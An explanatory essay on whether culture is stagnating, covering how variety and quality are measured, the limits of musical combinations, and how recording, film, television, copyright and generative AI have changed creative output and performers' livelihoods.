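# Technological change, cultural stagnation and the effect of generative AI on creative output

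## What would it mean for culture to stagnate, and how is it measured?

Cultural stagnation means that new books, films, songs, pictures and games are less novel, or matter less, than those of earlier decades. People have long claimed that this is happening, for different reasons. Some think an art form has only so many good ideas in it, so later artists find the best ones taken. Others think artists could still surprise their audiences, but markets and machines steer them toward whatever sold last year. Technology comes into both arguments. Recording, broadcasting, the internet and now generative AI (software that produces text, images, music or video on request) each changed what it costs to make a work and get it to an audience. Cheaper production should lead to more works, but most of the dispute is about whether it also leads to works that are different, or good, or that anybody wants.

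Part of the dispute is also about words. Rodas (2026) pointed out in *The contradiction of 'monoculture'* that critics now use "monoculture" for two opposite complaints. When Stephen Colbert's late-night show ended in May 2026, commentators mourned a lost monoculture in which much of the United States watched the same thing, as when an estimated 106 million Americans saw the last episode of *M\*A\*S\*H* in 1983. Other writers use the word to complain that things are too alike, such as coffee shops that all have the same exposed brick and vintage furniture. Both complaints could be right at once, because the first is about whether people watch the same things and the second is about how similar the things on offer are.

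### Four quantities

Creative output is the number of works that people release in a period, whether or not anyone uses them. Economists call the arrival of new works or creators "entry". Variety is how much the works in a set differ from one another, and homogenisation is a fall in variety across the works of many people. Quality is how much audiences or critics value a work. Use is how many people read, watch or play a work.

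Novelty is how far a single work departs from what came before, while variety is how much the works in a set differ from one another. If a thousand writers each produced a story unlike anything in print, but the stories all resembled one another, every story would be novel and the set would have almost no variety. In *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the disagreement over AI and culture to researchers treating the two as one. They add that the field has no agreed way to measure either across a whole population.

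In recorded music, output grew faster than listening in 2025. More than 100,000 new recordings a day reached streaming services, according to the *2025 Year End Music Report* (2026) by Luminate, an entertainment data company. Music Business Worldwide reported in *Half of all paid music streams globally derive from just 4 countries* that the services held 253 million tracks by the end of the year, 37.9 million more than a year before, and that almost half of them drew fewer than ten streams in 2025. The catalogue therefore grew by roughly 18%, while streams grew by 9.6%, according to Townsend's *Music streams grew by almost 10% to 5.1 trillion in 2025* (2026), so the average number of streams per track fell by about 7%.

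Concentration, the share of attention that goes to the few most popular works, is extremely high in music streaming. Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks* reports about 541,000 tracks with between 1 million and 50 million streams. They made up 0.2% of the catalogue but took 49% of all listening, and that excludes the biggest hits. These figures don't measure whether the songs sound alike.

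Average quality and the quality of the best works can also move in opposite directions. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) illustrate this with books in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*. If the number of new titles doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 and the added titles are as good as the rest, average quality stays the same, but the 100th-best book is better because it now ranks above 1,900 others rather than 900. If average quality falls as the number of titles rises, the 100th-best book may improve or worsen.

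Suppose the quality of books follows a bell curve, the number of new books rises from 1,000 to 5,000, and average quality drops by half a standard deviation (the usual unit of spread). The 100th-best book is still about a quarter of a standard deviation better than the 100th-best was before, while the single best book is, if anything, slightly worse. A critic who samples at random would correctly report that books had got worse, and a reader who looks only at the top hundred would correctly report that they had mostly improved. If average quality drops by a full standard deviation, the 100th-best book is worse too.

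### More works, less variety

Ecologists ran into a similar problem when they counted species, and their solution turns up throughout research on culture. A forest with ten species where one accounts for almost every tree seems less diverse than a forest with ten equally common species, though the count is the same. The usual starting point is Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain one would be about the species of a tree picked at random. Jost, in *Entropy and diversity* (2006), argued that entropy is an index of diversity and not diversity itself. Sixteen equally common species ought to count as twice as diverse as eight, yet their entropies, in base two, are 4 and 3. Taking the exponential of the entropy fixes this and gives an effective number, the number of equally common types that would produce the same entropy:

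D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of type i.

In a market with 100 works, ten in each of ten styles, every style has a share of 0.1 and the effective number of styles is 10. If someone releases 200 more works in one of these styles, that style has 210 of the 300 works, a share of 0.7, and each of the other nine has a share of one thirtieth. The entropy falls from 2.30 to 1.27, and the effective number of styles falls from 10 to about 3.6.

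Anyone who liked one of the other nine styles can still find the same ten works in it. Output has tripled, but variety, by this measure, has fallen by almost two thirds, so culture can accurately be described as both expanding and narrowing.

The size of the fall depends on how much weight the formula gives to common styles. Jost's formula belongs to a family whose members differ in this weighting. Simply counting the styles, which ignores their shares, still gives 10. Dividing one by the sum of the squared shares, which favours the most common styles, gives 2. So for the same 200 works, variety is unchanged by the simple count, falls by almost two thirds under Jost's formula and falls by four fifths under the sum of squares.

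The effective number also depends on whether the shares are of works or of use. If the audience ignores the new releases and keeps dividing its time evenly among the ten styles, the effective number weighted by use remains 10. But the narrowing still has a real effect, because a person who browses at random now lands in the crowded style 70% of the time instead of 10%, and has to work harder to find anything else.

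### What is peculiar about cultural markets

Whether new works differ widely or resemble one another depends partly on costs. For most cultural goods, nearly all the money goes into making the first copy, such as the writing, filming or studio time, and further copies cost almost nothing. *Organization of Arts and Entertainment Industries* (Caves, 2006) describes creative goods as having "infinite variety", meaning that there is no limit to the number of slightly different songs or novels people could make. How many get made depends on how the fixed cost of each compares with the total its buyers would pay.

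Anderson and Waldfogel (2015), in *Preference Externalities in Media Markets*, describe high fixed costs and differing tastes as the two basic features of media industries. Together, these make what a person can get depend on how many other people want the same thing. Daily newspaper markets tend to support a single paper, which has to suit everybody, while radio markets often support several different stations. A cheaper first copy loosens this constraint, since a work with a tiny audience can then cover its costs. The limit on attention is harder to loosen, because people have a fixed number of hours in the day, and a catalogue that grows faster than listening leaves less listening time for each work.

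The last peculiarity is that nobody can reliably predict what will succeed. Caves calls this the "nobody knows" property, after the screenwriter William Goldman's line about Hollywood that "nobody knows anything". Makers spend the money before they learn what buyers think, and the response is usually disappointing. The Complete Review, a book review site, cites a figure from Caves's earlier book on creative industries that 80% of albums and 85% of singles fail to recover their costs.

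*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) suggests that record companies are not simply bad at their jobs. The researchers built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, and the researchers used a song's popularity in this group as a measure of its quality. The rest could also see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The site divided them at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts. All the counts started at zero, so the songs' popularity developed separately in each world.

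The same songs had different success in different worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a second version, the site listed the songs in order of downloads, which made other people's choices more prominent, and success became more unequal and harder to predict. The researchers say that real markets differ a good deal from a website with 48 songs, but they expect social influence to be stronger in those markets because of marketing and press attention. The result matters for counting works because, if nobody can predict which works will succeed, extra releases are worth something even when most of them flop. A few become hits that no gatekeeper would have backed, and economists call this gain the random long tail.

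Generative AI mainly lowers the cost of making the first copy of a work. A developer trains a model on a very large collection of existing text, images, music or video until it has picked up the statistical patterns in them. A user then describes what they want in a short prompt, and the model produces a new item, usually within seconds or minutes. The labour of drafting, drawing or recording shrinks to writing prompts and choosing among the results. Reimers and Waldfogel quote one company that promises customers a "human-level book in under 30 minutes". A work made almost wholly this way is AI-generated. A work is AI-assisted if a person used a model for part of the job, whether small or large. In a 2025 survey of 1,229 authors that Reimers and Waldfogel cite, 45% used AI to help with their work. Generative AI does not give readers more time to read. It may also change the quality of works,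 by letting people produce fluent prose who could not write it before, so its effect may differ from that of a cheaper printing press.

### The measuring tools and their weak points

To measure variety in text, researchers mostly use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, images or songs so that similar works lie close together. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test of language models on marketing ideas, uses the standard method. A separate model turns each response into 1,024 numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. The distance between two responses is one minus the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so it is 0 for identical texts and 1 for arrows at right angles. The variety of a set is the average distance over all pairs.

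Like the effective number, this average can fall when works are added and none are removed. If works in the same style were at distance 0 and works in different styles at distance 1, the 200 additions would lower the average for the ten-style market from about 0.91 to 0.50.

More worryingly, the distance depends on things other than content. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) collects evidence that longer texts score as more similar whatever they are about, and that unrelated texts can score as quite similar because the arrows tend to bunch in a narrow cone. If AI help makes people write longer stories, those stories could look more alike for that reason alone. A single score is also hard to interpret, a complaint that *GENIE* (2026) makes about novelty and diversity measures in general. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*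 (2026) sensibly fixed a set of measures in advance, some based on embeddings and some on counts of shared words and phrases, so that the researchers could not pick a favourite afterwards.

Researchers usually measure quality over long periods with critics' retrospective lists, such as a magazine's 500 greatest albums. They count how many entries come from each year and treat the counts as a record of good and bad years. These lists underrate recent work because critics need time to make up their minds. The magazine *Sight and Sound* has polled critics on the best films every ten years since 1952, and Chantal Akerman's *Jeanne Dielman*, from 1975, did not come first until 2022. Because the number of places is fixed, a list can rank years against each other but cannot show that quality rose in all of them.

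Sales and ratings have the opposite bias, because old works have had longer to collect them. Reimers and Waldfogel correct for this with Amazon ebooks. They recorded each book's number of ratings at two dates about a month apart, estimated how fast ratings grow at each age, and used those rates to project every book's ratings to age five. The correction assumes that new books will age as older ones did. Ratings are also a rough guide to sales, with a correlation of nearly 0.4 a month after publication and 0.6 after about seven months. A count of ratings also measures use rather than merit. Reimers and Waldfogel seem to have accepted this, since the current revision is titled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026).

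Economists often summarize the value of all works to the public in one figure, consumer surplus, which is the value people get from works beyond what they pay. A reader who would have paid $15 for a $10 novel gains $5. Researchers don't observe the $15, so they estimate it with a model. In the simplest model Reimers and Waldfogel describe, surplus is proportional to log(1 + Σ exp(δⱼ)), where δⱼ is the appeal of book j. Unappealing books add almost nothing to the sum, and even good books add less to surplus when there are many already.

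Estimates of the surplus gained from AI can depend heavily on the details of the model. The January 2026 version of Reimers and Waldfogel's paper put the possible long-run gain at a quarter to a half. A later version gave 7% for 2025 alone, and in the current abstract, surplus rises "only modestly". The long-run and one-year figures are not directly comparable, but a reader who knew only the January figure would have a very different picture.

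Finally, a before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that AI caused a change, because many other things also changed after 2022. Difference-in-differences compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose the average new travel guide drops from 50 ratings to 30 while the average new law book drops from 50 to 45. The estimated effect of AI is then 15 of the 20 lost ratings, assuming that travel guides would otherwise have lost 5, like law books. The method's weak point is this assumption, which no one can check. Reimers and Waldfogel count a category as highly exposed to AI if its growth in new titles was in the top quarter of the 30 they studied, so a category that boomed for some other reason would also count as exposed. AI reached the slower-growing categories too, so the comparison group is not really unaffected and the method probably understates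 the effect.

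## Can an art form run out of new works to make?

As a young man, the philosopher John Stuart Mill worried that composers would run out of new music to write. Music had helped him recover from a depression that began in the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty, but he wrote in his *Autobiography* (1873) that he was seriously tormented by "the thought of the exhaustibility of musical combinations". An octave contains only five tones and two semitones, which composers can combine in a limited number of ways. Few of those ways are beautiful, and Mill supposed that earlier composers had already found most of them, which left no room for many more Mozarts. He later found this worry rather comic, and compared himself to the philosophers in *Gulliver's Travels* who feared that the sun would burn out.

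Mill was right that the number of possible melodies is limited, and two people have generated all of them for a simple case. Damien Riehl, a copyright lawyer and musician, and Noah Rubin, a programmer, wrote software that produces every 12-note melody using the 8 pitches of a major scale (counting the top note). Each note can be any of the 8 pitches, so there are 8¹², or 68,719,476,736, melodies. According to Input, a technology magazine, the program generated 300,000 melodies a second, fast enough to finish in under three days. Riehl and Rubin gave the melodies away to help songwriters defend themselves against lawsuits over tunes they had never heard. The collection has since grown to 471 billion melodies, according to Riehl's *All the Music* page.

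If each of the 253 million tracks on streaming services used one of the 68.7 billion melodies, picked at random, together they would use less than 0.4% of them. By this measure, music is far from running out. But many tracks would still share a melody. With n tracks and N melodies, the expected number of matching pairs is about n²/(2N), which here is 466,000. There would be an even chance of at least one match after only about 309,000 tracks, roughly three days of new uploads at the 2025 rate.

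The result also depends heavily on how long a melody has to be. With 8 notes instead of 12, there are only 16.8 million melodies, and the same tracks would use each one about 15 times. George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord", which a court found infringed an earlier song, has an eight-note tune that uses three pitches. There are 6,561 such tunes, according to All the Music's *FAQs*.

The number of possible works is far larger when more pitches and instruments are allowed. In *The Rarity of Musical Audio Signals Within the Space of Possible Audio*, Collins (2024) calls the eight-pitch scheme a "straw model". He counts about 10²² melodies of 16 steps across two octaves, and about 10¹⁵⁰⁵ ways for a 30-piece orchestra to play a single bar. By comparison, the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Collins concludes that computers using all the physical resources in the universe would get through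 only a tiny fraction of the musical possibilities.

### Why real tunes overlap

However, composers keep returning to a central pitch and prefer small steps to large leaps, so they don't choose notes at random. Frieler and Riedemann (2009), in *Is incidental re-creation likely to happen in pop music?*, asked people to invent short, catchy melodies over the same very common chord sequence, and Collins reports that some of the melodies overlapped. Frieler and Müllensiefen (2020), in *Neue Entwicklungen in der forensischen Musikpsychologie*, describe an analysis in which pop melodies consisted entirely of short snippets found in many other songs, especially when rhythm was ignored.

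Clustering raises the expected number of matches, which equals the number of pairs of tracks divided by the effective number of melodies (one over the sum of the squared shares, the same measure used for variety). If habit and taste cut the effective number a thousandfold, to about 69 million, the expected matches among 253 million tracks would rise from 466,000 to 466 million. The thousandfold cut is only an illustration, but a huge space of possible melodies can feel crowded without extreme clustering.

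Songs do sometimes resemble earlier ones by accident. The philosopher P.D. Magnus (2022), in *Interlude*, gives the example of Sam Smith's 2014 hit "Stay With Me", which resembles "I Won't Back Down" by Tom Petty and Jeff Lynne. Petty called it "a musical accident no more no less", and Smith's song now credits Petty and Lynne as co-writers.

Two songs can share a tune and still be different songs, though. "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", "Baa, Baa, Black Sheep" and the alphabet song all have the same melody, which surprises many people. Frieler and Müllensiefen think that commercial pop uses fairly standard rhythms, chords and melodies, and that most of its innovation is in sound and arrangement. Magnus adds that performers can vary timbre and timing without limit, so a familiar passage can be rewarding again when someone else performs it. Running out of melodies would therefore matter less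 than Mill thought.

### Have earlier artists taken the best ideas?

Mill also worried that few combinations are good and that most of the good ones have already been used. Counting combinations can't settle that, so Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, looked for an answer in the historical record. In *Where's Today's Beethoven?*, he asked why nobody has surpassed Beethoven in 200 years, although far more people now have the education and the tools to try.

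Karnofsky counted the artists, writers, composers and scientists whom critics most admire, from 1400 to 1950. Their number rises over time. Per head of population it is roughly level, apart from a somewhat higher rate in the arts between about 1450 and 1650. It clearly declines only when he divides by "effective population", his estimate of how many people had enough education and health to have a realistic chance of doing top work. For later decades he used lists of the best films, albums, television shows and video games. Films and albums decline while television and games rise, and the four together show no obvious collapse until he adjusts for population. He says he doesn't particularly stand behind the adjusted charts for this period.

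Karnofsky considers three explanations. In the "golden age" explanation, some past societies were better at producing great work, and people today could perhaps learn to copy them. In the "bad taste" explanation, critics overrate the past. He favours "innovation as mining", in which people find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more effort.

If creating new works is like mining, output per person should surge when people first enter a field in large numbers and then decline for a long time, and most of his charts show this pattern. If golden ages were the explanation, some late peaks should be higher than the early ones, but he finds few of these, and he hasn't heard a convincing account of what past societies did better. Ancient Greece is the hard case for the mining explanation, since 66 of the 72 significant figures before 400 BCE in his data came from there. He thinks the Greeks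 stand out mainly because they were early, just as the first person to work on a jigsaw makes the most noticeable progress.

Karnofsky also finds some evidence that bad taste skews rankings toward older work. Rankings of the greatest baseball and basketball players lean toward earlier eras too, even though he has little doubt that the standard of play has improved. He also doesn't believe that the number of great films has been falling since before 1970, although the critics' list implies it has. But he doesn't think taste can explain why science has followed the same path as art.

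The lists may be a bigger problem than he allows, because they have a fixed number of places. If critics spread those places evenly over the years, the number per potential film-maker would fall as the pool of potential film-makers grew, even if films kept getting better. Concert programmes and school syllabuses also have limited room. So part of the adjusted decline probably comes from how many artists the public can remember, which has little to do with how many ideas are left.

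Karnofsky's evidence about science doesn't depend on critics in this way. He uses *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors compared productivity growth with the number of researchers. American productivity growth has been roughly constant since the 1930s while the number of researchers has soared, and they found similar trends in farming and computer chips.

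This is good evidence that technical ideas have become harder to find, but it is weaker evidence about art. A constant growth rate means larger absolute gains every year, so it is a different kind of quantity from a count of admired composers, and Karnofsky grants that the units are hard to compare. Researchers also have to learn earlier work before they can go beyond it, while a songwriter can write a good love song without knowing most of the earlier ones.

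### New tools and the space of possible works

Noah Smith, an economics blogger, ties the mining argument to particular technologies. In *Why has American pop culture stagnated?*, Smith (2025) suggested that established formats may be running out of easily found novelty. In a later review that Asia Times republished, he gave the example of the electric guitar. After the pickup was invented, which turns a string's vibration into an electrical signal, musicians spent several decades discovering what the instrument could do. Eventually they had "mined out" the possibilities and a canon formed. Violins and oboes were perfected centuries earlier, which Smith thinks is why string orchestras are now in effect "cover bands". Other writers blame risk-averse companies or a more cautious public, but Smith thinks those explanations can't account for why some formats are flourishing while others decline.

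Under Karnofsky's mining hypothesis, art as a whole would slow down as ideas are used up, whereas in Smith's version a new technology makes new ideas available. Smith still finds this pessimistic, because it means every burst of creativity is temporary and nobody knows how to speed up the next invention.

Smith's own review includes a fact that is awkward for the theory: films have become much cheaper to make, yet he says he has not discovered a single good, little-known independent film in the 2020s. One explanation could be that cheaper cameras only let more people make the same kind of film, while the pickup let guitarists make sounds that nobody had heard. That seems reasonable, but if we decide only afterwards which inventions opened up something new, the theory would fit any history.

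The synthesizer and sampling more clearly enlarge the space of possible works. Suppose a synthesizer could play each of the 68.7 billion melodies in 1,000 distinguishable sounds, and listeners treated the same tune in a different sound as a different piece. There would then be 68.7 trillion possible pieces, and random matches among 253 million tracks would drop from 466,000 to about 466.

With sampling, a musician copies part of an existing recording, alters it and builds a new track around it. The new track can then be sampled too, so sampling adds to the stock of material instead of depleting it. The 253 million tracks make 32 million billion possible pairs, without counting the choice of which seconds to use from each.

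Musicians may not use the extra room, though. Frieler and Müllensiefen observe that digital studios, sample libraries and ready-made loops encourage musicians to rework other people's material. But producers also use these tools to assemble songs from formulas that have already sold, because listeners tend to like what they know. Copyright law can also limit what musicians make. In 2018 an American appeals court upheld about $5 million in damages against the writers of "Blurred Lines" for infringing a Marvin Gaye song. The case centered on the groove and overall impression of the two songs, whereas earlier disputes had usually been about melody. If courts treat style as property, musicians take a bigger risk when they rework other people's music.

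### Boredom as a source of novelty

Audiences may tire of artists who repeat themselves. Mill noticed that the pleasure of a mere tune "fades with familiarity", and the psychologist Colin Martindale built a theory of art history on the same idea. *Aesthetic Evolution* (Martindale, 1986) starts from experiments in which people preferred moderately stimulating things to very dull or overwhelming ones. Repetition makes anything less stimulating, so if artists kept producing similar works, audiences would gradually like them less.

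Artists therefore have to keep making their work more stimulating. Composers can't keep getting louder, and a painter in a religious age who already paints the crucifixion has no weightier subject left. But artists can keep becoming less predictable, and Martindale thinks this pressure is why music moved by small steps from Bach to John Cage's *4′33″*, which consists entirely of silence. He reports that measurements of poetry, painting and music support the theory. He also uses it to explain why Egyptian painting changed so slowly, since much of it went into sealed tombs, where nobody could get tired of it.

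Critics of earlier theories like this one objected that a new generation has no reason to be bored by what bored the previous one. Martindale answers that audiences change gradually. Nearly everyone who read French poetry on 2 January 1650 had also been reading it the day before, and the few newcomers had to catch up or go along with the majority. This is persuasive if people encounter works in roughly the order they were made, but a listener with a streaming subscription can ignore current music and start with recordings from 1920.

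Even if Martindale is right, most people may get little from the novelty. He expected art to change fastest when artists work mainly for one another, because they see more of it and tire of it sooner. Karnofsky suspects that obsessive listeners find some modern composers more original than Beethoven, but that everyone else enjoys them much less. An art form could keep producing new works indefinitely and still run short of ones that a wide public likes.

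If an art form ran out of new works, most people might not notice, since they have so much old work to choose from. Gwern Branwen's *Culture Is Not About Esthetics*, which comes with the advice "Don't take this too seriously", takes this argument to an extreme. If everyone received 100 free apples a week, an apple farmer would be wasting his time, and Branwen thinks novelists are in a similar position. Reading 100 winners of science fiction's two main prizes at one a week takes about two years, or eight with sequels and runners-up. At three minutes each, the 253 million tracks on streaming services would fill about 25 lifetimes of 500,000 hours.

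Branwen sets out a formal argument that society ought to discourage new art. Its premises are that society ought to discourage waste, that making something new is wasteful if an existing thing meets the need equally well, and that existing art would satisfy people as well as new art does.

The answer depends almost entirely on whether old art is as satisfying as new art. Branwen imagines a reader, Bob, who wants a novel about pirates fighting ninjas, and doubts that Bob is so picky that none of the 32 million books in the Library of Congress would please him as much. But Bob would have to find that book, and he may want to read what his friends are reading. Many readers could already read only cheap old books and choose not to. Branwen attributes this largely to marketing and habit. That may be partly right, but it implies that readers are mistaken about what they enjoy. The simple formula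 for consumer surplus gives Branwen some support, because each new work adds less when there are already many, but it always adds something.

Branwen makes an exception for young media. The best arcade games of the 1980s struggle to compete with mediocre modern ones, so video games may not yet have enough masterpieces. But it is hard to know when a medium has stopped being young. Branwen cites a figure of 5,490 films released in 1917, already far more than anyone could watch. Someone who applied the argument that year might have concluded that cinema needed no new films, a decade before films had sound.

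## Did recording, film and broadcasting shrink or enlarge the arts?

When sound came to cinema in the late 1920s, film-makers could use spoken dialogue and make musicals, but thousands of cinema musicians lost their jobs. Recording and television had similarly mixed effects. Economists have two main explanations for why new technology can give audiences more while making life harder for many performers. One concerns performances that machines can't speed up, and the other concerns those they can copy.

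### Why live performance gets dearer

In *Performing Arts*, Baumol and Bowen (1966) argued that the cost problems of theatres and orchestras come from the nature of the work. Output per hour had grown by about 2% a year across the American economy for half a century, but a live show leaves little room for labour-saving inventions. New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)* quotes their best-known example, a 45-minute Schubert quartet, which still takes four players a combined three hours of labour, as it did when Schubert wrote it.

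Musicians can take other jobs, so their pay has to rise roughly in line with everyone else's. Suppose a factory worker makes one shirt an hour, and both the worker and a musician earn enough in an hour to buy one. A quartet that takes three hours of musicians' labour in total then costs three shirts. If factory output per hour grows by 2% a year and pay keeps up, after 50 years both earn 2.7 shirts an hour. The quartet still takes three hours of labour, so it costs eight shirts, and after a century it costs about 22. Economists call this the cost disease.

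The name "cost disease" is a little misleading, because the factory worker can still pay for the whole quartet with three hours' work. Patti (2019), in *Baumol Effect Is A Blessing, Not A Disease*, reports the economist Alex Tabarrok's argument that quartets have become more expensive only because other industries have become more productive. People could go to as many concerts as before and still have more shirts. Baumol later wrote, as quoted in *Baumol's common cold*, that even services like these share indirectly in productivity growth. For instance, musicians who fly to a concert spend less time travelling than those who went by coach.

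The cost disease need not eliminate live performance, but it makes cheaper substitutes more tempting over time, and recording is a very cheap one. In a 500-seat hall, the quartet's three hours of labour come to about 22 seconds per listener. If a million people hear a recording of the performance, that falls to about a hundredth of a second, excluding the work of making and selling the records.

### Why copies favour a few performers

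The Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* describes how Sherwin Rosen, an economist at the University of Chicago, explained in 1981 why the best-paid performers earn far more than those just below them, although most people can barely tell the difference. His explanation needs two conditions: copies must be cheap, so that one performance can reach everybody, and a worse performer must be a poor substitute for a better one. Listening to two mediocre comedians, for example, isn't as good as listening to one funny one.

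Suppose ten towns each have one singer and 1,000 music lovers, who would pay $10 to hear the best of the ten singers and $9 to hear any of the others. With no competition, each singer charges the full amount, so the best earns $10,000 a night and the others earn $9,000 each. Then broadcasting lets the best singer reach all ten towns at almost no extra cost. The local singers can cut their prices, but below $2 a head they would rather do something else. At $2, their listeners pay $7 less than the show is worth to them. The best singer can match that by charging $3, so a price just under $3 wins every listener and brings in almost $30,000 a night.

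The star was only 11% better than the others, but now earns nearly three times as much as before while they earn nothing. Listeners benefit because they pay less and nine of the ten towns hear a better singer. But they now have only one singer available instead of ten, and singers' total income has dropped from $91,000 to less than $30,000. Real markets don't go this far, because tastes differ and people get bored of the same singer.

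Rosen thought that stars are at least slightly more talented than their rivals. *Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005) argues that they need not be. In Adler's theory, people enjoy artists more when they can talk about them with others, so one of several equally good singers can become a star by being the one everybody knows. The music-download experiment by Salganik and colleagues suggests that Rosen and Adler are each partly right, since a song's success depended on both its quality and other people's choices.

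### What television did to entertainers

Koenig (2023), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, used the arrival of television in the United States to test Rosen's theory. Early stations couldn't record or relay shows well, so most filmed live near their own antenna. A new station therefore gave local entertainers a far bigger audience. In an earlier draft, Koenig estimated that live shows had reached 1,165 people on average, while a typical station could reach about 75,000 households.

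Koenig used difference-in-differences to compare 722 local labour markets in census data from 1940 to 1970, covering actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers. Television stations might have opened where show business was already growing, but the government ranked places for licences by fixed characteristics such as population. A further check comes from 1948, when the regulator found an error in its model of how signals travel and stopped issuing licences for four years. Some places that were next in line got no station, and top pay among their entertainers did not jump.

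A local television station roughly doubled the share of entertainers among the top 1% of American earners, from 4% to 8%. The share between the 95th and 99th percentiles rose by about half, though Koenig can't rule out that it didn't change. Entertainment jobs paying between the 25th and 90th percentiles became scarcer, and low-paid ones became more common. Where people could receive a television signal, the number of entertainers fell by about 13%, though the margin of error runs from about 1% to 22%.

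The draft has some evidence on why the jobs disappeared. When television arrived, spending on grandstand shows at county fairs fell but spending on rides and candy held up, as one would expect if people stayed at home to watch similar acts on television. The draft also estimates that the highest-paid local entertainers earned about 20% more after a station opened. Top pay rose only where several stations competed to hire people, so a large audience alone wasn't enough to raise it.

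Koenig traced 59 of the new stars in the 1940 census, and roughly 60% were already in the top tenth of earners. After videotape arrived in 1956, stations could show programmes from elsewhere, local filming declined, and the effect on local top pay disappeared. Korla Pandit, an organist who had a popular show in Los Angeles, was reportedly giving piano lessons and playing at shopping mall openings by the 1960s.

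Koenig's study is strong evidence that television shifted pay toward top earners, and reasonable evidence that it eliminated jobs. Koenig measured pay and employment, so the study doesn't show whether television made entertainment better or more varied.

### Sousa and the two-cent royalty

Musicians worried about machines long before television. In *The Menace of Mechanical Music* (1906), John Philip Sousa, America's most famous bandleader and the composer of "The Stars and Stripes Forever", attacked the phonograph and the player piano, which plays itself from a paper roll. He predicted that children who could hear music without effort would stop practising, so amateurs would disappear and music teachers would lose their work. Mothers would put babies to sleep by machine, and the "national chest" might shrink.

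Sousa admitted that he also had a financial complaint. Companies could buy one copy of his sheet music, record it and sell thousands of discs without paying him. He warned that composers would lose their incentive to write if this continued. *John Philip Sousa and “The Menace of Mechanical Music”* (Warfield, 2009) shows that the article was part of a campaign for royalties. Sousa's income depended on amateurs who bought his sheet music and then came to his concerts, so recordings threatened both sources of income.

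Sousa's opponents called him a hypocrite because his own band made some 1,770 recordings. He was also inconsistent about copying. As a young man he had orchestrated and conducted Gilbert and Sullivan's *H.M.S. Pinafore* when almost no American producer paid them for it.

In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that piano rolls were not copies under existing law. Congress changed the law the next year, letting composers decide whether to allow the first recording of a piece. After that, anyone could record it for two cents a copy. In 1914 composers and publishers founded a society, ASCAP, to collect royalties. Sousa later said that Edison's talking machine had done more for good taste in music than anything else in the world, though Warfield points out that by then he no longer mentioned the amateurs.

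Amateur music didn't disappear, though people may well have played less at home once they could hear a tune without playing it. Sousa told Congress that young people used to sing outside every house on summer evenings. A senator replied that people probably sang less because they no longer lived so close to nature. Neither had figures. Sousa's warning about composers was never properly tested, because three years later Congress required that composers be paid. Recording also created new kinds of work. Many later musicians wrote for the record itself and used the studio to compose.

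### The cinema orchestras

Silent films usually came with live music, but after *The Jazz Singer* in 1927 cinemas began replacing their musicians with soundtracks, and the musicians had no royalties to live on. In November 1928 the show-business newspaper Variety (1928) listed 19 cinemas in and around New York where the Loew's chain had dropped its musicians and organists. The following year Joseph Weber, president of the American Federation of Musicians, told TIME's *Music* column that 10,000 musicians were out of work. As a union leader he had reason to choose a high number, but he gave it before the slump was at its worst, so the Depression can't explain most of the losses.

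The union tried to win over the public with advertisements that showed a robot plucking a harp while a dog howled. According to Local 802 AFM's *Musicians vs the Talkies*, it took 2% of members' pay and had a fund of $1.5 million by the end of 1928. Smithsonian Magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots* puts the cost of the advertisements at more than $500,000. They didn't work, and in July 1929 a Fox executive cited in *The Birth of the Talkies* said that cinemas were doing 30% more business than in 1928. Some cinemas kept a few musicians on weekly pay, and *Labor Troubles* describes players who performed for about ninety seconds a show.

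Sound film destroyed musicians' jobs that film itself had created only a few decades earlier. Izod suggests in *Screen Tests* that Britain's growing cinemas had hired musicians who would otherwise have lost their work as music-hall audiences shrank. When sound film arrived, no new industry absorbed the orchestras as readily. In Sydney, unemployed musicians asked the Australian prime minister for a special tax on film companies to support them, according to the Australian Press Association's *Movie Musicians*. He was sympathetic, but told them to try to settle it with the companies first.

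The gains from soundtracks went to studios, cinema owners and the much smaller number of musicians who played on them. Audiences gained too, though not equally everywhere. Villages where a lone pianist had accompanied films could now hear a full orchestra, while cities with good cinema orchestras lost them. Every audience heard the same recorded performance, so there was less variety in how film music was played. But composers could now fit a score exactly to the pictures, and film-makers could build a whole film around songs.

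### Does paying creators lead to more and better work?

Sousa's claim that composers write less when nobody pays them has some support from an earlier period. *Copyrights and Creativity* (Giorcelli and Moser, 2020) studies Italian opera after Napoleon's conquests. Lombardy and Venetia adopted French copyright law in 1801, which gave composers rights for life and their heirs another ten years. Other Italian states that came under French rule from 1804 got France's new civil code, which didn't include copyright, and they went without it until the 1820s or later. The timing of French rule depended on Napoleon's victories and had little to do with opera.

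Giorcelli and Moser collected data on about 2,600 operas from eight states between 1770 and 1900. After 1801, the number of new operas in Lombardy and Venetia rose by 157% compared with the states without copyright. The new operas were also more successful. More of them appear in a standard reference work on notable performances, reached the Metropolitan Opera in New York in the twentieth century or later, or were still on sale at Amazon in the 2010s.

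The likely reason is that copyright let composers charge theatres for every performance, whereas previously they had earned a single fee when they delivered an opera. This gave them a financial reason to write operas that theatres would want to put on again. Gioachino Rossini once announced that, because theatres in Naples paid too little, his operas there would have "nothing new in them but the variations".

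The comparison may exaggerate the effect. If composers moved to Milan or Venice for the better pay, some of the operas written there would have been written elsewhere anyway. However, Giorcelli and Moser also found more new operas when the remaining states adopted copyright between 1826 and 1840, which makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to migration.

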